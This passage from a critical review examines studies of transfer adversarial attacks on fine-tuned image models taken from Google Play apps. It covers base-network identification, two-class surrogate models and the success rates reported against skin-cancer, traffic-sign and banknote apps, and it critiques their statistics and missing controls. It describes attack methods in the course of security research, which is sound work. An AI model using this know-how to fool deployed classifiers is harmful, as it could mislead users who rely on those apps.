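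To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need two base networks, A and B, with the same architecture and training pictures but different random starting weights. The researcher would tune a target model from A, compute altered images on A and on B with the same method and budget, and try both sets on the target. Both sets can succeed because networks of that kind resemble each other, but only the images made on A also benefit from weights shared with the target, so the difference in success measures inheritance. Repeating the test on a target tuned from B would check whether A is just the better network to attack from.

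In a hypothetical example, if images from A fooled the target 90% of the time and images from B 80%, the shared weights would account for 10 points. Without the comparison to B, the 90% would have looked like strong evidence of inheritance. The perturbation budget should also be small, because if pixel values can change by up to 8 out of 255, both sets might succeed almost every time and leave no difference to measure.

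None of the attack experiments above included this control, but Wang and colleagues came close in a test designed to identify which public network a model came from. For each candidate network, they made an image whose features on that network were all near zero. A head given only zeros returns its constants b_k, which are nearly equal, so the scores are unusually even. The researchers measured how unequal the scores were with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for complete equality to 1. Google had released two versions of InceptionV3 with the same architecture and different weights. The coefficient was below 0.075 when the image and the model came from the same version, and above 0.751 when they came from different versions.

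In frozen models, then, precise control of the features requires the right weights, not just the right architecture. But this result concerns a pattern of scores rather than misclassification, and an image that fails to bring the other version's features to zero might still disturb them enough to cause an error. The case for inheritance is therefore stronger for targeted attacks than for untargeted ones, where the question is more open. The face attack produced the chosen name, out of 65 possible names, in 92.6% of attempts, which a general tendency to make mistakes would hardly explain.

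### A test on 60 networks

The largest recent comparison concerns detectors of faked faces, not phone apps. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors by combining six architectures, two kinds of pretraining (ImageNet or face recognition) and five sets of fake images. For each detector, they altered 2,000 fakes to fool it, changing each pixel value by at most 8 levels out of 255, and then tested the altered fakes on all the other detectors. An attack succeeded if the target detector had caught the original fake but accepted the altered version as real.

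They used two attacks: AutoAttack, which combines several standard methods, and CW-EOT, which looks for alterations that still work after small rotations, shifts and added noise. To isolate each factor, they compared pairs of detectors that shared it with pairs that did not, holding the other recorded properties fixed.

| Shared by both detectors | Gain with AutoAttack | Gain with CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
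| Exact architecture | 22.34 points | 13.48 points |
| Kind of pretraining | 9.39 points | 21.25 points |
| Set of fake images | 3.19 points | 19.03 points |
| Broad type of architecture | 3.73 points | 7.12 points |

Every factor made a difference, so neither explanation is sufficient by itself. Mamede and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning does not erase sensitivities acquired in pretraining. But "shared pretraining" here means the same kind of pretraining, and two detectors with different architectures can't have started from the same weights. Much of the pretraining effect may therefore come from the models having learned the same things from the same images, as the rival explanation holds.

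The published averages allow a rough estimate of how often attacks transferred between detectors with the same architecture and the same kind of pretraining. AutoAttack examples made on one detector fooled a detector with different pretraining only 2% or 3% of the time, depending on the direction. One in six of those pairs had the same architecture, so even if they produced every success, their average could not be above about 18%. All pairs with the same architecture averaged about 25%, and four in nine of them also had the same kind of pretraining. To bring the average up to 25%, those four in nine must have averaged at least about a third.

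A common architecture therefore doesn't explain all of the transfer in this experiment, and pretraining adds a good deal. The calculation can't separate the effects of shared weights and shared pretraining pictures, because the two kinds of pretraining differ in both. Separating them would require two base networks trained separately on the same pictures. Mamede and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

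The same experiment is a reason not to overstate the practical importance of inheritance. On average, an image altered on one detector fooled another 7.21% of the time with AutoAttack and 19.52% with CW-EOT. The researchers then counted a fake as successful if any eligible version of it fooled the target. After they excluded sources that shared the target's architecture or its complete set of fakes, 60 to 80 versions of each image remained, and an average of 64.48% of the fakes got through. This is an upper limit, since an attacker would have to try the versions and see the answers. But someone who owns the app can do that, so not knowing the base network would inconvenience an attacker more than stop them.

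### Whether robustness is inherited too

A fine-tuned model might inherit resistance as well as weaknesses if its base network was trained to withstand attacks. Suppose no alteration within the budget moves a robust base network's features by more than ρ (rho). After tuning, the features of x and x′ differ by at most ρ + 2D, by the same bound. A linear head then gives both the same label if its margin for x over every other class b exceeds ‖w_a − w_b‖ · (ρ + 2D).

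However, robustness is harder to inherit than weakness. An attack succeeds if the features of one altered picture and one guide image stay close enough after tuning, while robustness requires small drift for every alteration of every picture the app might receive. Ordinary retraining uses only unaltered photographs, so it does nothing to keep the drift small on altered ones. Freezing the layers removes the drift, but the new head may still leave too small a margin. With ρ = 0.5 and a weight difference of length 1, a picture with a margin of 0.4 has no guarantee of robustness even when D is zero.

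There is little evidence on how this works in practice, and none of the experiments above started from a base network trained to resist attacks. Ban and Dong mention earlier work that adds adversarial examples to the pretraining, and a separate fine-tuning method meant to keep the robust features a network has already learned. The need for a special method suggests that ordinary fine-tuning loses some of these features, though it doesn't show how much is lost. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) assumes a defender who cannot influence the pretraining but fully controls the fine-tuning, which is also the position of most app developers. In September 2026, Mamede and colleagues still listed as future work the question of whether robust pretraining would reduce transfer to the tuned model.

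## The first attack on models from Google Play apps (2021)

Wang and colleagues built their own target models, so they knew which base network each one came from and how much of it they had retrained. Someone who extracts a model from an app has to work out both. Huang, Hu and Chen developed a way to identify the base network and tried it on models from Google Play. They looked for the public network that most resembled the app's model, used that network to compute altered images, and gave them to the app's model. They presented the results at the International Conference on Software Engineering in May 2021.

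### From 62,822 apps to 85 models

The researchers downloaded 62,822 apps from Google Play categories related to images, such as photography, social networking and shopping. Their software unpacked each app, looked for files with names typical of TFLite models, ran each file on random data and discarded those that did not work. This left 267 models from 101 apps. Photography apps had the most, with 108 models in 34 apps. The 101 apps are 0.16% of the collection, far below the 2.3% found by Almeida and colleagues, who searched popular apps for models in many more formats.

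Of the 267 models, 182 were unchanged copies from Google Mobile Vision, a ready-made package for app developers. Huang and Chen later wrote that the package's default models detect faces, barcodes and text, so the 182 files are probably copies of a few networks.

When many apps share a model, a weakness in it affects all of them and is slow to fix. Google can retrain the model, but an app that includes its own copy keeps the old version until the developer publishes an update.

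Copies also distort the statistics. Researchers who attacked all 182 files could report 182 successes after testing only a few networks. Huang and colleagues avoided this by setting the copies aside, which left 85 models, but they therefore never attacked the models that appeared most often.

The 85 still included seven pairs of identical models, each pair from two different apps. The researchers suggested that the developers had either used the same public network or taken the model from one another. A model in a photo app was also the same as one in an app for animated pictures, except for one extra layer.

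### Two measures of similarity

To compare two models, the researchers turned each into a list with one entry per layer. An entry contains the layer's identifier, its shape and its data type. One entry from a MobileNetV1 model, for instance, has the shape 1 × 112 × 112 × 32 and the type uint8, the 8-bit whole numbers of a quantised model. Two entries match only if all three parts agree. The researchers then looked for the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of matching entries that occurs in the same order in both lists, with gaps allowed:

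structural similarity = 2 × matching layers / (layers in model 1 + layers in model 2)

If a developer replaces the last layer of a 66-layer base network with a new classifier, the other 65 layers still match, so the similarity is 2 × 65 / (66 + 66), or 98.5%. If the developer replaces that layer with three new ones, the app's model has 68 layers and the similarity is 130/134, or 97.0%. The researchers counted a similarity of at least 80% as a match. Two 66-layer models need 53 matching layers to reach that threshold, so they can differ in up to 13.

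An extra layer in the middle lowers the score only slightly, because the subsequence can skip it. But if the public network stores 32-bit decimals and the app's version stores 8-bit whole numbers, no entries match and the score is zero, even though the developer started from that network. Renaming every layer has the same effect. A high score can also be misleading, because a developer can copy MobileNet's published design and train it from scratch without using any of Google's weights.

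For pairs that reached 80%, the researchers also compared the weights. They subtracted the weights of each layer from those of the layer in the same position in the other model, and counted the two layers as identical only if the result was zero:

parameter similarity = longest unbroken run of identical layers / layers compared

Huang and Chen, who kept this measure but based the structural one on edit distance instead, give an example with a MobileNetV2 of 156 layers. A developer who follows TensorFlow's tutorial freezes 154 of them and trains a new classifier, which gives 154/156, or 98.72%. The same formula gives some odd results for other changes:

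| Change to a network of 156 layers | Longest identical run | Parameter similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Only the last two layers differ | 154 | 98.7% |
| Only layer 79 differs | 78 | 50.0% |
| Layers 79 to 156 all differ | 78 | 50.0% |
| Every weight changes by one millionth | 0 | 0% |

Changing one layer in the middle halves the score, as does changing 78 layers at the end. Retraining every layer, even slightly, reduces the score to zero, although the model may behave almost exactly as before. Quantisation can also reduce it to zero, because rounding changes the weights.

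So parameter similarity detects frozen layers well, but it can't measure how much retraining has changed a model's features, and an attack's chance of transferring depends on that change. In the ant-and-bee test by Wang and colleagues, the attack worked almost equally well on the model with frozen layers and the fully retrained one, although parameter similarity would have been close to 100% for the first and probably close to zero for the second.

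### How many models matched a public network

Huang and colleagues compared each of the 85 models with the networks on TensorFlow Hub and kept the closest match. For 43 models (50.59%), the structural similarity was above 80%. All 43 matched networks that process images, not text or speech. Of these, 21 matched MobileNetV1 or V2 and three matched other image classifiers. Another 11 matched object detectors, seven matched DeepLabv3, which traces the outlines of objects, and one matched PoseNet, which locates parts of the body.

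The paper's introduction and conclusion instead state that 61.18% of the 85 models, or 52, are more than 80% similar to networks on TensorFlow Hub. In the results, however, 52 is the number of models, apart from the Google copies, that resemble another model in the collection. The 61.18% figure therefore seems to come from the wrong comparison, and 50.59% is the more reliable one.

The researchers describe all 43 models as fine-tuned. Structure alone wouldn't prove this, but they also report that the app models always shared some layers' parameters with the public networks. This is good evidence of copying, because networks trained separately would almost never arrive at identical weights. Six of the 43 had a parameter similarity above 95%, which suggests feature extraction.

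More than 43 of the 85 models may be fine-tuned, because the structural measure can miss quantised and renamed networks, and the comparison covered only networks on TensorFlow Hub. The 43 identified models came from at most 43 apps, or 0.07% of the apps collected. The study found that developers who used their own TFLite models often started from a public network, but that few apps contained such models.

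### The attack on ten models

The researchers chose ten MobileNet-based models from the 43. For each model, they picked ten pictures from the internet that suited the app's task, such as pictures of ten kinds of plants for a plant app. They ran 11 attack methods on the base network they had identified, then gave the altered images to the app's model. As a control, they repeated the attacks using a randomly chosen public network.

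Two researchers inspected the images, and an alteration that a person could recognise counted as a failure. Otherwise any wrong label counted as a success. (The paper calls the main attack "targeted", but this means only that the attacker knows the base network, not that the attack aims at a particular wrong label.)

Each model received 110 altered images from each version of the attack. The published success rates convert to these numbers of errors:

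| What the model recognises | Similarity to base network (%) | Errors, identified network | Errors, random network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancers | 98.46 | 63 | 34 | 29 |
| Pokémon characters | 96.67 | 50 | 22 | 28 |
| Scenes | 81.27 | 31 | 2 | 29 |
| Plants | 74.96 | 30 | 16 | 14 |
| ImageNet objects | 48.03 | 29 | 0 | 29 |
| Products | 47.02 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| Flowers | 46.61 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
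| Actors | 45.55 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Traffic conditions | 44.97 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Spoiled fruit | 29.79 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| All ten | | 248 of 1,100 | 74 of 1,100 | 174 |

The mean success rate was thus 0.23 with the identified network and 0.07 with a random one. (The skin-cancer model is apparently not the one that Huang and Chen attacked in 2022, since the developer of that one had retrained every layer.)

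The models would probably have made some of these errors on the unaltered pictures too. With the random network, the Pokémon model misclassified exactly two images in ten under all 11 methods. The skin-cancer model misclassified three in ten under ten of the methods and four in ten under the other. Such different methods are unlikely to produce the same number by chance. The plant model also seems to have misread one unaltered picture, because its error rate never fell below one in ten in either version of the attack. The researchers do not mention removing pictures that the models already misread.

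If those six pictures caused an error every time, they account for 66 of the 248 errors with the identified network and 66 of the 74 with the random one. Excluding them leaves 182 errors in 1,034 attempts (17.6%) with the identified network and 8 in 1,034 (0.8%) with the random one. The attack's success rate is then lower than reported, but the benefit of choosing the right network looks larger, because the random network hardly worked.

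Huang and colleagues also compared the two versions for each of the 110 combinations of model and method, and report that the identified network did at least as well in 99% of them. It did better in 71, equally well in 38 and worse in one. In many of the ties, neither version fooled the model even once.

### What "all ten apps" means

Success on all ten apps means only that each model misclassified at least one altered image. Only 17 of the 110 combinations of model and attack method produced errors on at least half of the model's ten images, and 26 produced none. By the same loose standard, the random-network attack succeeded on four apps, although most of the models' errors in that test were probably ordinary mistakes.

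A low attack success rate does not show that a model is safe either. Mamede and colleagues point out that an attack may transfer badly because the surrogate is a poor match for the target, even if the target isn't robust. The fruit model, which made only four errors, was also the least similar to its base network, so a better surrogate might have caused more errors.

The average of 23% also includes methods that an attacker would soon abandon. An attacker with a copy of the app can try all 11 methods and keep the one that works best on its model. In the published results, the best method for each model fooled it on 20% to 90% of the images, with an average of 50%. This average somewhat overstates the attacks' success, because the same ten images were used to choose the best method and to measure it, and because it includes images the model misread before any attack. But it is closer than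 23% to what a patient attacker could achieve. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025), which draws on more than 20,000 transfer comparisons, reports that attacks using only the base network's weights can approach white-box performance.

### Which methods worked

Three of the methods (Boundary Attack, DDN and DeepFool) look for an alteration just large enough to change the surrogate's answer. Together they produced 26 errors in 300 attempts with the identified network and 18 with the random one. Six misread pictures would account for 18 errors across the three methods, which leaves about eight of the 26 that the alterations caused.

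The fast gradient sign method and the L2 and L-infinity versions of BIM and PGD did much better, with 140 errors in 500 attempts against 37. These attacks change the image as much as a fixed limit allows. Their better results support the earlier suggestion that an attack carries over better if it pushes the image well past the base network's class boundary, which may explain why Wang and colleagues and Abdelkader and colleagues got conflicting results.

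The methods within the second group are harder to rank because their budgets differ. The single-step FGSM fooled the models on 27% of the images with a budget of 0.02, and the L-infinity version of PGD fooled them on 28% with 0.05. FGSM did about as well with less than half the budget, which is consistent with the finding in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) that single-step attacks transfer somewhat better than multi-step ones. But the iterative BIM reached 39% with a budget of 0.05, so the results don't consistently favor single-step attacks.

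The Inversion Attack had the highest average, 40%, but it is unclear what this method was. Huang and colleagues describe a procedure that uses gradient descent to revise an image repeatedly according to the model's confidence, and they cite work on recovering private training data. Foolbox, an open-source library with counterparts to all 11 methods, has an attack of the same name that only turns an image into its negative.

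A negative of an image would be obvious to a person and would look the same whichever network the attacker had chosen. Its success rate should have been the same in both versions of the experiment, but it was 40% with the identified network and 7% with the random one. The researchers probably used something other than a negative, or ran the two versions differently. The main result holds either way, because without this method the average success rates are 20.8% with the identified network and 6.7% with the random one.

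The salt-and-pepper attack, which scatters extreme pixel values over the picture, fooled the scene model on seven images in ten with the identified network as surrogate and on none with the random one. Foolbox's version increases the noise until the surrogate misclassifies the image. As with any method that stops as soon as it succeeds, the amount of alteration can differ between surrogates even when the maximum budget is the same. If the identified network tolerates more noise than the random one, its images end up noisier, and the app's model may misclassify them for that reason alone.

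### The correlation of 0.93

The models closest to their base networks made the most errors. Huang and colleagues reported a Pearson correlation coefficient of 0.93, where 1 means all points lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 means there is no linear relationship. They concluded that models more similar to their base networks are more vulnerable.

The published numbers do give 0.93. Ranking the models by similarity also gives exactly the same list as ranking them by errors. This exact match is partly luck, because in three of the nine neighbouring pairs the order depends on a single image out of 110.

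The two most similar models have a strong influence on the result. Without them, the correlation across the other eight is 0.84.

Errors from the random-network attack also rise with similarity (correlation 0.86), which the attacker's knowledge of the base network can't explain. This is probably because the pictures misclassified before any attack were concentrated in the skin-cancer, Pokémon and plant models, which are among the four most similar. Those pictures raise these models' error counts regardless of what the attack does.

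Subtracting the random-network rate from the identified-network rate for each model shows how much the base network itself contributes. This gain correlates with similarity at about 0.76 (0.77 from the unrounded numbers). Four models gained almost the same amount, 28 or 29 errors, although their similarities range from 48% to 98%.

Subtraction is somewhat unfair to the top models, because an attack can't add an error on a picture the model already gets wrong. Leaving out the six suspect pictures and calculating the error rate on the rest gives a correlation of 0.89. The relationship holds under each of these checks, but its strength depends on how a few pictures are treated.

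All these figures are imprecise because they come from only ten models. The standard 95% confidence interval is about 0.73 to 0.98 for a correlation of 0.93, and about 0.24 to 0.94 for 0.76. These intervals also assume a random sample of models, but the researchers chose theirs by hand.

There are reasons to doubt the similarity values in the table. The table doesn't name the measure, but it is probably parameter similarity, because all ten models came from the group with a structural similarity above 80% and seven of the listed values are below that. The ImageNet model's value of 48.03% is particularly puzzling. The model performs the base network's original task, and its file has the name under which Google distributed its own 8-bit MobileNetV1. It may be that public network, in which case its similarity should be close to 100%.

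Changing that one value to 100 would lower the correlation with total errors from 0.93 to 0.90 and raise the correlation with the gain from 0.77 to 0.95. The correction might be wrong, since a developer can retrain a network and keep the old file name. But a result meant to apply to apps in general shouldn't depend so much on one doubtful entry.

The researchers also write that success grows quickly as similarity rises from 40% to 50%, slowly from 50% to 80%, and quickly again above 80%. Only one of the ten models falls between 50% and 80%. Five others have similarities between 44.97% and 48.03%, and their error rates range from 7% to 26%. Ten models are too few to establish a curve with three different slopes, and something other than similarity may explain much of the variation among those five.

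The researchers concluded from the correlation that developers should change both the structure and the parameters of a public network as much as possible. This does not follow if the changes are slight. A developer could reduce the parameter similarity to zero by briefly retraining every layer, but the ant-and-bee test suggests that the model might remain almost as vulnerable. Testing the advice would require tuning the same base network for the same task in several ways, measuring how much its features change, and attacking every version.

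### The missing MobileNet control

All ten targets were MobileNets, but the network used in the random-network attack was chosen at random from TensorFlow Hub and could have a quite different architecture. When this attack did worse than the main attack, the reason may be that its network lacked the target's original weights or that it wasn't a MobileNet.

How well an attack transfers between models can depend heavily on their architectures. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) found that untargeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers with an iterative version of FGSM transferred almost 100% of the time between shallower and deeper networks within the DenseNet, ResNet and VGG families, but often much less to other architectures. *BlackboxBench* (2023) also found substantial transfer within every family it tested, but more varied results between families. Unlike a base network and an app's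 model, these networks had learned the same task, so the exact rates don't carry over to the app study.

The 23% and 7% figures are compatible with both explanations. The control described earlier, which here would be a second MobileNet of the same version with separately trained weights, could have distinguished between them.

Of the 24 app models that matched a public image classifier, 21 matched a MobileNet, so an attacker who always guessed MobileNet would usually have been right. Three of the ten models in the experiment had "mobilenet" in their file names. Choosing a network at random is a weaker strategy, so beating it does not show that the similarity search is much better than an informed guess at identifying the base network.

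The experiment shows that someone could fool some real app models with images altered using a public neural network, without computing gradients on the app models or knowing their training data. The sample of ten models and hand-picked pictures is too small and selective to estimate how often this would work on other apps. The experiment also doesn't show whether inherited weights or a common architecture made the attacks work, because the researchers did not test a separately trained MobileNet.

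## Attacks that imitate the developer's training (2022)

The base networks that Huang and colleagues used in 2021 had learned to recognise ImageNet's classes, not the apps' own. An attack on such a network pushes a photograph of a flower away from whatever ImageNet class the network assigns to it, which may make little difference to a classifier trained on flowers. Attacking the app's own model would avoid this mismatch, but a TFLite file gives no gradients. Google once had a tool for turning TFLite files back into trainable models, but it has been obsolete since version 1.9 of TensorFlow. Huang and Chen considered writing conversion rules by hand and decided that such rules would soon be out of date and would miss operations that developers had defined themselves. (Zhou and colleagues later automated the conversion, with a reported success rate of 92.6%.)

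In *Smart App Attack*, Huang and Chen instead trained a surrogate the way the developer had probably trained the app's model. The attacker starts from the same base network, freezes the same layers and trains the rest on pictures of the app's classes. The surrogate is an ordinary TensorFlow model, so the attacker can compute its gradients, and it has learned part of the app's task.

They argued that a new attack was needed because earlier ones worked only when the developer had frozen every copied layer. This overstates the problem, since Wang and colleagues had fooled their ant-and-bee model almost as often after retraining all of its layers.

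### Building a two-class surrogate

The attacker first has to identify the base network. Huang and Chen again required a structural similarity of at least 80%, but calculated it from the edit distance, the number of layers one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one model's list of layers into the other's:

structural similarity = (layers in both models − edit distance) / layers in both models

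If replacing a layer counts as one edit, two 66-layer models with nothing in common would score 66/132, or 50%, and the threshold would allow 26 layers to differ instead of the 13 allowed in 2021. If it counts as two edits, a deletion and an insertion, the formula gives the same values as the 2021 measure. Huang and Chen give the range as 0 to 1, which fits the two-edit count better, so changing the formula probably made no difference.

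Parameter similarity then indicates which layers the developer froze, unless the developer retrained all of them.

Next, the attacker chooses a class to attack, using the app's file of class names, and collects pictures of it and of one other class. Two classes are enough because the attack only has to make the app's model give some wrong answer. A two-class model learns a single boundary, of the kind a linear head draws between any two of its classes, and the attacker needs pictures of only two flowers instead of 102. (Huang and Chen call the class under attack the "targeted class", although the attack is untargeted in the usual sense.)

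The attacker runs the pictures through the app's model, keeps those it classifies correctly, and splits them into a training set and a test set. The attacker also randomly rotates and flips the training pictures to add variety. Huang and Chen require the surrogate to be at least as accurate on the test set as the app's model. Taken literally, this means 100% accuracy, since the test set contains only pictures that the app's model classified correctly.

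The basic attack uses an arbitrary second class. An enhanced version uses the class that the app's model most often confuses with the class under attack. To find that class for a traffic-sign model, Huang and Chen entered only pictures of "no passing" signs and counted the labels it returned. The model labelled 532 correctly. Its most common error, made on 32 pictures, was to give the label of another sign that differs only in the shape of a red car. The enhanced attack trains the surrogate to separate these two signs, on the theory that a smaller change is enough to push a picture across the boundary between classes the model already confuses.

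When the developer freezes every copied layer, an attacker may not need to train anything. The copied layers are public and the new classifier's weights are in the app's file, so combining the two should reproduce the app's model, apart from the effects of quantisation. Huang and Chen did not compare their surrogate with such a copy.

### The laboratory tests

Huang and Chen built their own target models and changed one thing at a time: the base network, the dataset, the number of retrained layers or the attack method. For each test they collected 50 pictures of one class from the internet, so each picture accounts for two percentage points of the result. The target classified all 50 correctly before any alteration, which excludes the ordinary mistakes that had inflated some of the 2021 results.

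In the table, "noise" is the Clipping-Aware Noise attack, "base network" is the 2021 attack, and the last two columns are the basic and enhanced versions of the new attack. All the targets used feature extraction.

| Target and attack method | Base network | Two-class, any second class | Two-class, most confused class |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Different base networks (flowers, noise)* | | | |
| MobileNetV2 | 14% | 36% | 44% |
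| InceptionV3 | 4% | 12% | 22% |
| ResNet50V2 | 6% | 14% | 20% |
| *Different datasets (MobileNetV2, noise)* | | | |
| CIFAR-10 objects | 6% | 14% | 24% |
| Traffic signs | 34% | 72% | 78% |
| Flowers | 14% | 38% | 48% |
| *Different methods (MobileNetV2, flowers)* | | | |
| FGSM | 16% | 34% | 40% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 4% | 12% | 20% |
| Noise | 14% | 36% | 46% |

The new attack did better than the old one in every row, usually by a factor of two or more. Choosing the most confused class added another three to five errors in 50.

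The differences between base networks are harder to interpret. Huang and Chen conclude that the attack's effectiveness does not depend on the base network, although the basic version fooled the MobileNetV2 target three times as often as the InceptionV3 one. They suggest that more accurate models are more sensitive to alterations. The MobileNetV2 target was the most accurate, at 86.08%, but the ResNet50V2 (82.45%) and InceptionV3 (73.73%) targets were about equally easy to fool despite their difference in accuracy. Three models are also too few to establish such a rule.

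The traffic-sign model was by far the easiest to fool, with success rates of 0.34 for the 2021 attack and 0.72 and 0.78 for the new ones. Huang and Chen attribute this to how similar traffic signs are. However, they attacked only one class in each dataset (stop signs, airplanes and bougainvillea). Other classes might have given quite different results, so the differences between datasets may partly reflect the choice of class.

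A model may confuse classes that don't look alike to a person. The model most often confused bougainvillea with anthurium, perhaps because of its texture, although people would probably pick pelargonium as the most similar flower. Airplanes were most often confused with trucks.

### Random noise as the main attack method

Most of these tests used Clipping-Aware Noise with a budget of 20. Huang and Chen list it as a white-box attack, but it does not use gradients. They cite Rauber and Bethge's *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling* (2020) for the method. Attacks of this type draw random noise without regard to the picture, scale it to a chosen size and add it, and Rauber and Bethge describe them as naive. Rauber and Bethge contributed a quick way to correct for clipping. When noise pushes a pixel value beyond black or white, clipping brings it back and shrinks the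 total change, so the noise has to be slightly larger to begin with.

Foolbox, the software library that Huang and Chen used, has four versions of this attack. Two draw the noise once, so the surrogate has no influence on the altered picture, and all three surrogates should do equally well apart from chance. The other two draw noise repeatedly, 100 times by default, so they can keep a pattern that fools the surrogate. Huang and Chen do not state which version they used, but it was probably a repeated one, because the gap between the surrogates is too large and too consistent to be luck.

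In that case the surrogate only filters random patterns and doesn't guide the attack, which differs from the mechanism that motivated the study. The missing gradients also become irrelevant, because an attacker with the app's file could test the same random patterns on the app's own model and keep any that worked. Huang and Chen did not try this, so the tests with noise don't show whether using a surrogate works better than this simpler approach.

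The FGSM row is better evidence for the original idea because FGSM follows the surrogate's gradient. With FGSM, the basic two-class surrogate fooled the target on 17 pictures, while the base network fooled it on 8. If we treat these as separate samples of 50 pictures, two equally good surrogates would differ by that much about one time in 15. The result supports the idea but needs repeating on other classes.

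The three methods also had very different budgets. With 150,528 pixel values per image, each from 0 to 1, noise with an L2 size of 20 changes each value by about 0.05 on average. FGSM changed each value by half as much, 0.025, and was nearly as successful. The Carlini and Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools the surrogate, had a budget of 0.2. If that is also an L2 size, it was a hundredth of the noise budget. The attack's low success rates are therefore not good evidence that it is a weak method. Huang and Chen noticed that its images looked almost identical to the originals, while those from the other two methods had faint alterations visible on close inspection.

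### Retraining more layers

The 2021 study found more errors in models closer to their base networks, but its ten models also did ten different tasks. Huang and Chen ran a fairer test with MobileNetV2 and the flower pictures, keeping the task the same and varying only the retraining. They retrained between 0 and 60 of the top copied layers together with the new classifier and attacked each model with noise.

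| Copied layers retrained | Base network | Two-class, any second class | Two-class, most confused class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 36% | 48% |
| 10 | 16% | 52% | 58% |
| 20 | 12% | 54% | 62% |
| 30 | 12% | 50% | 56% |
| 40 | 20% | 58% | 66% |
| 50 | 14% | 50% | 60% |
| 60 | 16% | 56% | 62% |

The base-network attack appears to be weaker against retrained models. It fooled the frozen model on 22% of the pictures and the retrained models on 15% on average. One would expect this if retraining moves the app's features away from the public ones.

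But the frozen model was tested in all four sets, each time with the same base network, flowers, attack method and budget. The base-network attack succeeded 14% of the time in the other three sets, and the average of the four is 16%, almost the same as for the retrained models. The apparent decline comes from one high measurement, so the experiment gives no reliable evidence that retraining weakened the attack.

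Results for the two-class surrogates were steadier. On the frozen model, the basic version scored 36%, 38%, 36% and 36%, and the enhanced version 44%, 48%, 48% and 46%. These small differences reflect repeated runs of the test, probably with the same pictures. A new set of 50 pictures could change the scores much more. For 18 errors in 50 (36%), the 95% confidence interval runs from about 24% to 50%.

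Retraining did not weaken the two-class attacks. The basic version averaged 53% on the six retrained models, and the enhanced version averaged 61%. Each result was higher than all four for the frozen model, though the results showed no clear trend between 10 and 60 layers. The increase may be real for this flower, but Huang and Chen report only one trained model for each number of layers.

The surrogate and the target both learned to recognise bougainvillea from the same starting weights, so the increase may come from their retrained layers learning some of the same things. Retraining many layers on about 60 pictures per flower may also make a model more sensitive to any disturbance, but if that were the only cause, the base-network attack should have improved too, and it did not.

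This result counts against the 2021 advice that developers should change a public network's parameters as much as possible. If all the unfrozen layers changed, parameter similarity fell from about 99% to 60% during the experiment, because 94 of the 156 layers kept their weights. That drop did not measurably protect against either kind of attack.

The experiment provides less evidence about whether weaknesses pass from a base network to a fine-tuned model. Even in the most heavily retrained target, 94 of the 154 copied layers were frozen, so the attacks may have worked through features the target still shared with the public network. Huang and Chen did not test a fully retrained model in the laboratory.

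Inherited weights can't explain the gap between the old and new attacks either, since the base network and the two-class surrogates share them. The gap shows the value of knowing the app's task. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that pictures altered only to cross a boundary in the base network seldom fooled the tuned models. Huang and Chen did not run the control needed to measure the effect of inherited weights, a second two-class surrogate built on a MobileNetV2 with separately trained weights.

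### The 53 apps

Huang and Chen then collected 63,112 apps from image-related categories of Google Play, including medicine, vehicles and finance. They narrowed the collection in stages:

| Stage | Apps | TFLite models |
|---|---|---|
| Apps collected | 63,112 | |
| Apps containing TFLite models | 394 | 1,345 |
| After setting aside unchanged Google Mobile Vision models | 114 | 225 |
| Apps using transfer learning | 53 | 56 |
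| Apps counted as successfully attacked | 38 | |

As in 2021, the researchers did not attack the most common models, because 1,120 of the 1,345 models were unchanged copies from Google. The often-quoted 71.7% is based on 38 apps, which are a third of the 114 that contained other models and 0.06% of the whole collection.

The two studies probably examined many of the same apps, so the second is not an independent check on how common fine-tuned models are. Both found the same number of fine-tuned models in five of the seven groups of base networks. For example, each counted nine models based on the same object detector. The total rose from 43 to 56, mostly because the number of models based on DeepLabv3, the network that traces outlines, rose from seven to 17.

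Only 26 of the 53 apps did image recognition, while 11 located objects, 15 traced outlines and one estimated body positions. At least 12 of the 38 successes must therefore have been in apps that do something other than classify whole pictures. The two-class surrogate was designed to make a classifier choose the wrong label, and Huang and Chen do not explain what counts as an error when an app outlines a person. The app could draw the outline slightly wrong or miss the person entirely, which would matter very differently to a user.

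Even for classifiers, the criterion for success was loose because it set no minimum number of errors. If one error is enough, an attack that works on 5% of pictures has a 92% chance of counting as a success against an app when tried on 50 pictures. The published paper gives per-image rates for only three of the 38 apps, so readers can't calculate an average across all of them.

The reasons given for the 15 failures, missing class names and too few pictures, are obstacles to this particular attack. Someone who could work out the classes from the app's screen, or who had medical pictures, might fool the models easily.

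Huang and Chen also adapted the method to PyTorch Mobile, a rival to TFLite, and tried it on two randomly chosen apps. One tells people with impaired vision about obstacles and uses a MobileNetV2 with frozen layers. The other identifies crop diseases with an InceptionV3 whose top 20 layers the developer had retrained. For each app, Huang and Chen show one altered picture that fooled it, but they give no success rates. These examples show that the method can work outside TFLite, but not how often it succeeds there.

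### Skin cancer, traffic signs and banknotes

The three apps with published rates all used MobileNetV1, and the researchers tried 50 pictures on each:

| App | Copied layers retrained | Class under attack | Second class in the surrogate | Errors | Wrong answer in the published example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer | All | Melanoma | Nevus | 47 (94%) | Not recognised |
| Traffic signs | None | Stop | Do not overtake | 38 (76%) | Speed limit |
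| Banknotes | 28 | 500 rupees | 100 rupees | 28 (56%) | 2,000 rupees |

The surrogate had been trained to tell the correct class from the one the model most often confused with it, but in none of the three examples did the app answer with that second class. The skin-cancer model ranked nevus only third, with a score of 0.08. Three examples are too few to refute the theory behind the enhanced attack, and the other 110 errors may have followed it more closely. But they show that an attacker using this method can't count on choosing which wrong answer the app gives. For a blind user holding a 500-rupee note, hearing "100 rupees" could have quite different consequences from hearing "2,000 rupees".

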